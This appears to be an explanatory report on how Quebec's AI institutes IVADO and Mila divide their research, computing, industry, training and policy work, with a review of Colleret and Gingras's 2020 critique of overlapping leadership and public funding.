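Courville's side of the group deals more with conflicts between AI agents. For example, two agents might each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. Refusing earns more whatever the other agent does, so two agents that learn only from their own rewards tend to end up with 1 point each. Courville (2025) presented a remedy called opponent shaping in a November talk, *From Conflict to Cooperation*. Each agent takes into account how its behaviour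 will affect what the other learns. By cooperating only with agents that cooperate in return, it can teach the other that cooperating earns more, and both can earn 3. Regroupement 10 had planned to test this approach on language models that negotiate.

It is hard to judge how much the group achieved in 2025 and 2026. IVADO's page on it lists expected outcomes, including publications, open-source software, summer schools and advice to government, but no results. The group also has no separate published budget.

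## How do IVADO and Mila divide the work, and what do critics say?

Mila is an institute where machine learning researchers work together, while IVADO funds and connects researchers from many fields at its partner universities. Their roles in research and computing are clearly different, but they overlap much more in what they offer companies, professionals and governments.

| Function | IVADO | Mila |
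|---|---|---|
| Fields | AI across many disciplines, including operations research, health and law | Mainly machine learning and its uses |
| Research | Funds people, projects and research groups at universities | Brings professors and students together in one institute |
| Computing | Not among its listed services | Provides computing clusters for researchers |
| Companies | Connects them with researchers and helps finance joint projects | Partnerships, applied projects and start-up programmes |
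| Courses | Continuing education and online courses | Professional courses, many on responsible AI |
| Policy | Codes and guidance for political parties, buyers of AI and companies | A policy fellowship and courses for policymakers |

### Research and computing

Students who want to do a research master's or doctorate at Mila apply to the institute for a supervisor, according to the web page for Mila's *Rapport d'impact 2025-2026*. IVADO can give these students scholarships, but it has no laboratory they could join. Mila has more than 1,500 members and specialises in deep learning, while IVADO also supports lawyers, clinicians and political scientists.

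Computing matters more to Mila because its researchers train many versions of a model and compare the results. That takes a lot of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. In its 2021 brief to the Quebec government, Mila reported about 1.5 GPUs per researcher, against a target of four worked out with Canada's two other national AI institutes. If that ratio covered all 573 researchers Mila had then, it had about 860 GPUs and needed nearly 2,300 to meet the target. The numbers are old, but they show why shared computing is a large part of what Mila offers a professor.

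Mila also has a national role that IVADO lacks. In September 2026 it took charge of the federal AI strategy's work on open-source AI, according to *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026). People can usually download, modify and use open-source models for free. The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, put Mila's new funding "in the tens of millions" without giving a final figure. On the same day, Mila (2026) announced an open-source initiative with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

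### Companies, courses and foreign partners

A small company that wants help with AI could reasonably go to either institution.

At IVADO it would probably apply to DémultiplIA, a programme for 15 growing companies a year. According to IVADO's *DémultiplIA*, each company pays $5,000 a year for three years and must be able to spend at least $30,000 a year on research with academics. IVADO helps each company find one to five dollars of outside money for every dollar it invests. The company also gets scientific and business mentors, and MBA students from HEC Montréal work on its strategy. IVADO (2026) named 14 companies in this year's group.

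Mila's industrial partners can recruit its students, use its workspaces and open corporate laboratories there. Mila also has a team that develops AI systems with companies, and by 2021 that team had completed 112 projects, mostly with Quebec companies. Mila has since put more effort into start-ups. In early 2026 it was raising a venture capital fund with Inovia Capital, a Montreal investment firm, and hoped to reach US$100 million, according to BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research*.

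Companies that gave research contracts to IVADO or Mila could claim a tax credit of 14 to 30 percent of their spending, according to Colleret and Gingras.

Both institutions teach professionals too. They used to run a deep learning school together, and each has its own courses. Mila's include one on AI for public servants and one on responsible AI, called TRAIL. McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* says that AJung Moon, a robotics researcher at McGill and Mila, played a key role in shaping TRAIL.

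The clearest duplication between IVADO and Mila is in their foreign partnerships. In September 2026, IVADO and Inria, France's national institute for digital science, chose six projects for their exchange programme, according to IVADO's *Six projets retenus pour les semestres 2026 d'échanges franco-québécois en IA* (2026). Less than four weeks later, Mila (2026) announced closer research cooperation with Inria. The two agreements may serve different researchers, but Inria now has two partners in Montreal that share many professors.

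### Advice on politics, procurement and corporate governance

Much of IVADO's recent policy work is practical advice for people who make decisions about AI. Six weeks before Quebec's election of 5 October 2026, IVADO (2026) announced that four parties in the National Assembly had endorsed a code of conduct for AI in politics. IVADO developed the code with CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise in AI. The parties promised to be open about how they use AI and not to use it to make or spread content likely to mislead voters. IVADO and CEIMIA also offer training to party staff.

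The parties understood the code differently. The Coalition avenir Québec said it had committed to not using AI in the campaign at all, and Québec solidaire described an agreement among all the parties to do the same. But the code calls only for responsible and transparent use, and the Liberals' statement was closer to those terms. These differences would make it hard to agree on whether a party had broken its promise.

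IVADO issued three more policy publications by early December. IVADO's *Images intimes non consensuelles facilitées par l’IA* (2026) presents its assessment with the Eon Institute of gaps in how Canada and Mexico deal with intimate images made with AI without the subject's consent. In November, IVADO (2026), CEIMIA and the sustainability research network Future Earth Canada proposed 48 good practices for buying AI responsibly. IVADO's *Gouvernance de l’IA en entreprise* (2026), issued on 3 December, gives recommendations for companies' decision-making bodies.

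Mila does policy work as well, including a fellowship in AI policy and a course for policymakers. Some people have held positions at both institutions, including Catherine Régis, one of the three professors who directed work on the election code.

### IVADO Labs

IVADO Labs, which dates from October 2017, does different work from IVADO. IVADO might fund a professor to study better ways of scheduling cranes, while IVADO Labs would help a company build the scheduling software. In 2019, IVADO Labs worked with the logistics company Ray-Mont and the engineering firm SimWell to develop a system for planning operations, allocating storage space and scheduling cranes. Another early project, with Bell Canada, aimed to predict how complex a field repair would be.

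IVADO Labs later supported 43 company projects jointly with the Quebec government, according to the AI news site ActuIA. Quebec's 2019 budget also gave IVADO Labs its own $35 million, Research Money reported in *CAQ delivers “pragmatic” inaugural Budget with a focus on artificial intelligence*.

IVADO and IVADO Labs are easy to confuse because they share a name and some of the same people led both. Gilles Savard, IVADO's general director at the time, sat on the board of IVADO Labs, and Andrea Lodi, IVADO's scientific co-director, helped found it. But adding their budgets together overstates how much money IVADO had.

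### The 2020 study by Colleret and Gingras

Maxime Colleret and Yves Gingras study the history and sociology of science at Université du Québec à Montréal, which did not help found IVADO or Mila. They mainly argue that a small group of people both advised governments on AI and ran the institutions that received the money.

To test this, they collected the names of people on boards and advisory committees as of September 2019 and drew two maps with network software. The first links organisations that share members, with a stronger link the more members they share. The second covers 88 people and links any two who sit on the same board or committee. Bengio has the most direct links on it, to 77 others. Hélène Desmarais, who chaired IVADO Labs, and Martha Crago, McGill's vice-principal for research, come next with 43 each.

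Bengio had so many links because he held so many positions:

| Organisation | What it did | Bengio's position |
|---|---|---|
| Mila | Machine learning research | Scientific director |
| IVADO | Research funding and training | Scientific director |
| Scale AI | Promoted AI in industry with federal support | Board member |
| Creative Destruction Lab | Helped academics start companies | Chief scientist |
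| Quebec's AI steering committee | Advised Quebec on its AI strategy | Observer |
| Federal advisory council on AI | Advised the Canadian government | Co-chair |
| Element AI | Sold AI to companies | Co-founder and board member |

Colleret and Gingras counted $960.3 million in public money announced for AI in Quebec since 2016. Of this, they attributed $129.5 million to IVADO and IVADO Labs together, $144 million to Mila and $290 million to Scale AI. They estimated that organisations Bengio helped lead would control more than $550 million.

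Colleret and Gingras's best example of overlapping interests is the Quebec steering committee. Six of its 17 members and observers had positions at Mila, including its co-chair, Pierre Boivin. Marie-Josée Hébert, whose name is on IVADO's 2016 federal grant, was also a member and served as Mila's secretary. The committee recommended $80 million for Mila, $15 million of which depended on meeting milestones, and continued support for IVADO and Scale AI. Colleret and Gingras concluded that the committee behaved more like an interest group than an impartial panel.

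The critics did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The federal Conflict of Interest Act covers only public office holders, so their criticism is about the appearance of a conflict.

They also doubted that companies were contributing much. In the year to March 2019, Mila received about $14.5 million from the Quebec and federal governments, but only $194,000 in industry sponsorship and $264,000 in research contracts. Sponsorship and contracts together equaled about 3 percent of the public money, and some of the contracts may have come from public bodies. Mila had filed accounts with the federal corporate registry, but Colleret and Gingras found none there for IVADO Labs or Scale AI. Quebec's economy ministry had copies but refused to release them because they contained commercial information.

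Element AI worried them for a similar reason. In 2019, Quebec and its public pension fund manager agreed to invest about $132 million in the company. A year later, the American company ServiceNow bought it for less than half its earlier estimated value.

These examples reflect a broader objection to concentrating research money. Quebec produces only about 1 percent of the world's scientific publications, so the authors thought it should make sure it could use the other 99 percent instead of betting on one field, and largely on deep learning within it. They pointed out that Mila, IVADO, IVADO Labs and Scale AI received just over $80 million from Quebec in 2019, about $20 million more than the whole budget of the provincial fund for natural sciences and engineering.

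### How well the criticism holds up

The maps show who served together, but not who influenced decisions. A member of a 12-person committee gains up to 11 links at once, even without speaking at a meeting. Bengio was only an observer on Quebec's committee, and the study has no minutes or voting records showing what he or anyone else argued for. Although his 77 links are good evidence that he had access to almost everyone, they only weakly support the claim that he controlled the money.

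The claim that advisers helped fund their own institutions is strongest for Mila's $80 million from Quebec, because people with positions at Mila helped write the recommendation that the government followed. The claim doesn't fit IVADO's main grant at the time, which IVADO won in a national competition in September 2016, eight months before Quebec announced its committee and more than two years before the federal advisory council existed.

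Some of the totals need correcting:

- **IVADO:** without the $35 million for IVADO Labs, the study's figure falls from $129.5 million to $94.5 million.
- **Mila:** CNW's *100 millions de dollars pour la création de la grappe québécoise* (2017), a government press release, confirms that Quebec's $100 million was for a whole AI cluster, so the better total is about $124 million.
- **Scale AI:** the study credits it with $60 million from Quebec, but $40 million of that was for Scale AI and IVADO Labs together, according to a government release on CNW.

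These corrections change who received the money more than they change the total. The $960.3 million figure can still be right, because the money that didn't go to Mila was also for AI in Quebec.

Treating IVADO and IVADO Labs as one organisation probably didn't distort Bengio's position on the map much either. All five IVADO Labs directors named in the study also sat with him on at least one other body. Colleret and Gingras combined the two because IVADO Labs said on its website that it received money from IVADO's federal grant, and no public accounts showed how much.

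Mila's accounts are harder to interpret. They cover a single year, and Mila opened its new offices only two months before it ended. Companies may also have paid universities directly for work with Mila professors, in which case the money would not appear in Mila's accounts. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that having many industrial partners means receiving a lot of industrial money.

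### The case for shared leadership

Mila was open about wanting its people on advisory bodies. Its 2018–2023 plan included providing scientific leadership on important AI committees, as well as research and training. An older Mila web page calls IVADO "a close collaborator" and mentions Bengio's directorship there as part of the relationship.

A sensible argument for this is that few people in Quebec knew as much about machine learning as Bengio, and a government that excluded everyone with a position at Mila or IVADO would have lost much of the best advice available. A shared director could also help the two institutions plan around each other. They still built separate networks of companies. IVADO had more than 80 corporate partners by 2020, and Mila had more than 25.

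The institutions can also point to growth. In its 2021 brief, Mila reported that its researchers had increased from 230 to 573 in three years and its industrial partners from 19 to 60. It counted 1,889 scientific articles, more than a third of them with co-authors from industry, so companies were contributing researchers' time even when they paid Mila little. Mila reported these figures while asking for more support. They show that it grew quickly with public money, but not whether other fields or universities would have used the money better.

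### What has changed since

The most obvious change is that nobody has directed both institutions since Bengio left the two posts in 2025, although he still advises both. Mila's new fund with Inovia is another link to the 2019 network, in which Inovia had three representatives on Quebec's steering committee and an executive on Mila's board. Only a new map of today's boards would show whether the network as a whole has become less concentrated.

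In their study, Colleret and Gingras expected AI to follow nanotechnology from excitement to disappointment, a prediction that now looks wrong. They were right that institutions with large grants would keep asking for more. Hemmadi (2026) reported in January, in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*, that Mila, its two counterparts and CIFAR had asked the federal government for $434 million in new funding.

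Quebec has continued to give Mila more than IVADO. In May 2024 it promised IVADO $8 million until 2026 for its operations and for programmes that help Quebec organisations adopt AI (CNW, *Consolider l'écosystème québécois de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2024). Mila received $21 million while Bengio was still its scientific director (CNW, *Intelligence artificielle (IA)*), and it announced another $36 million in February 2026 (Mila, 2026). In April 2026, Université Laval welcomed $2 million over two years for its own AI institute (Université Laval, 2026).

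It is unclear whether Quebec has renewed IVADO's $8 million. IVADO still has its federal grant for R3AI, so losing the provincial money would probably hurt its work with companies more than its research.
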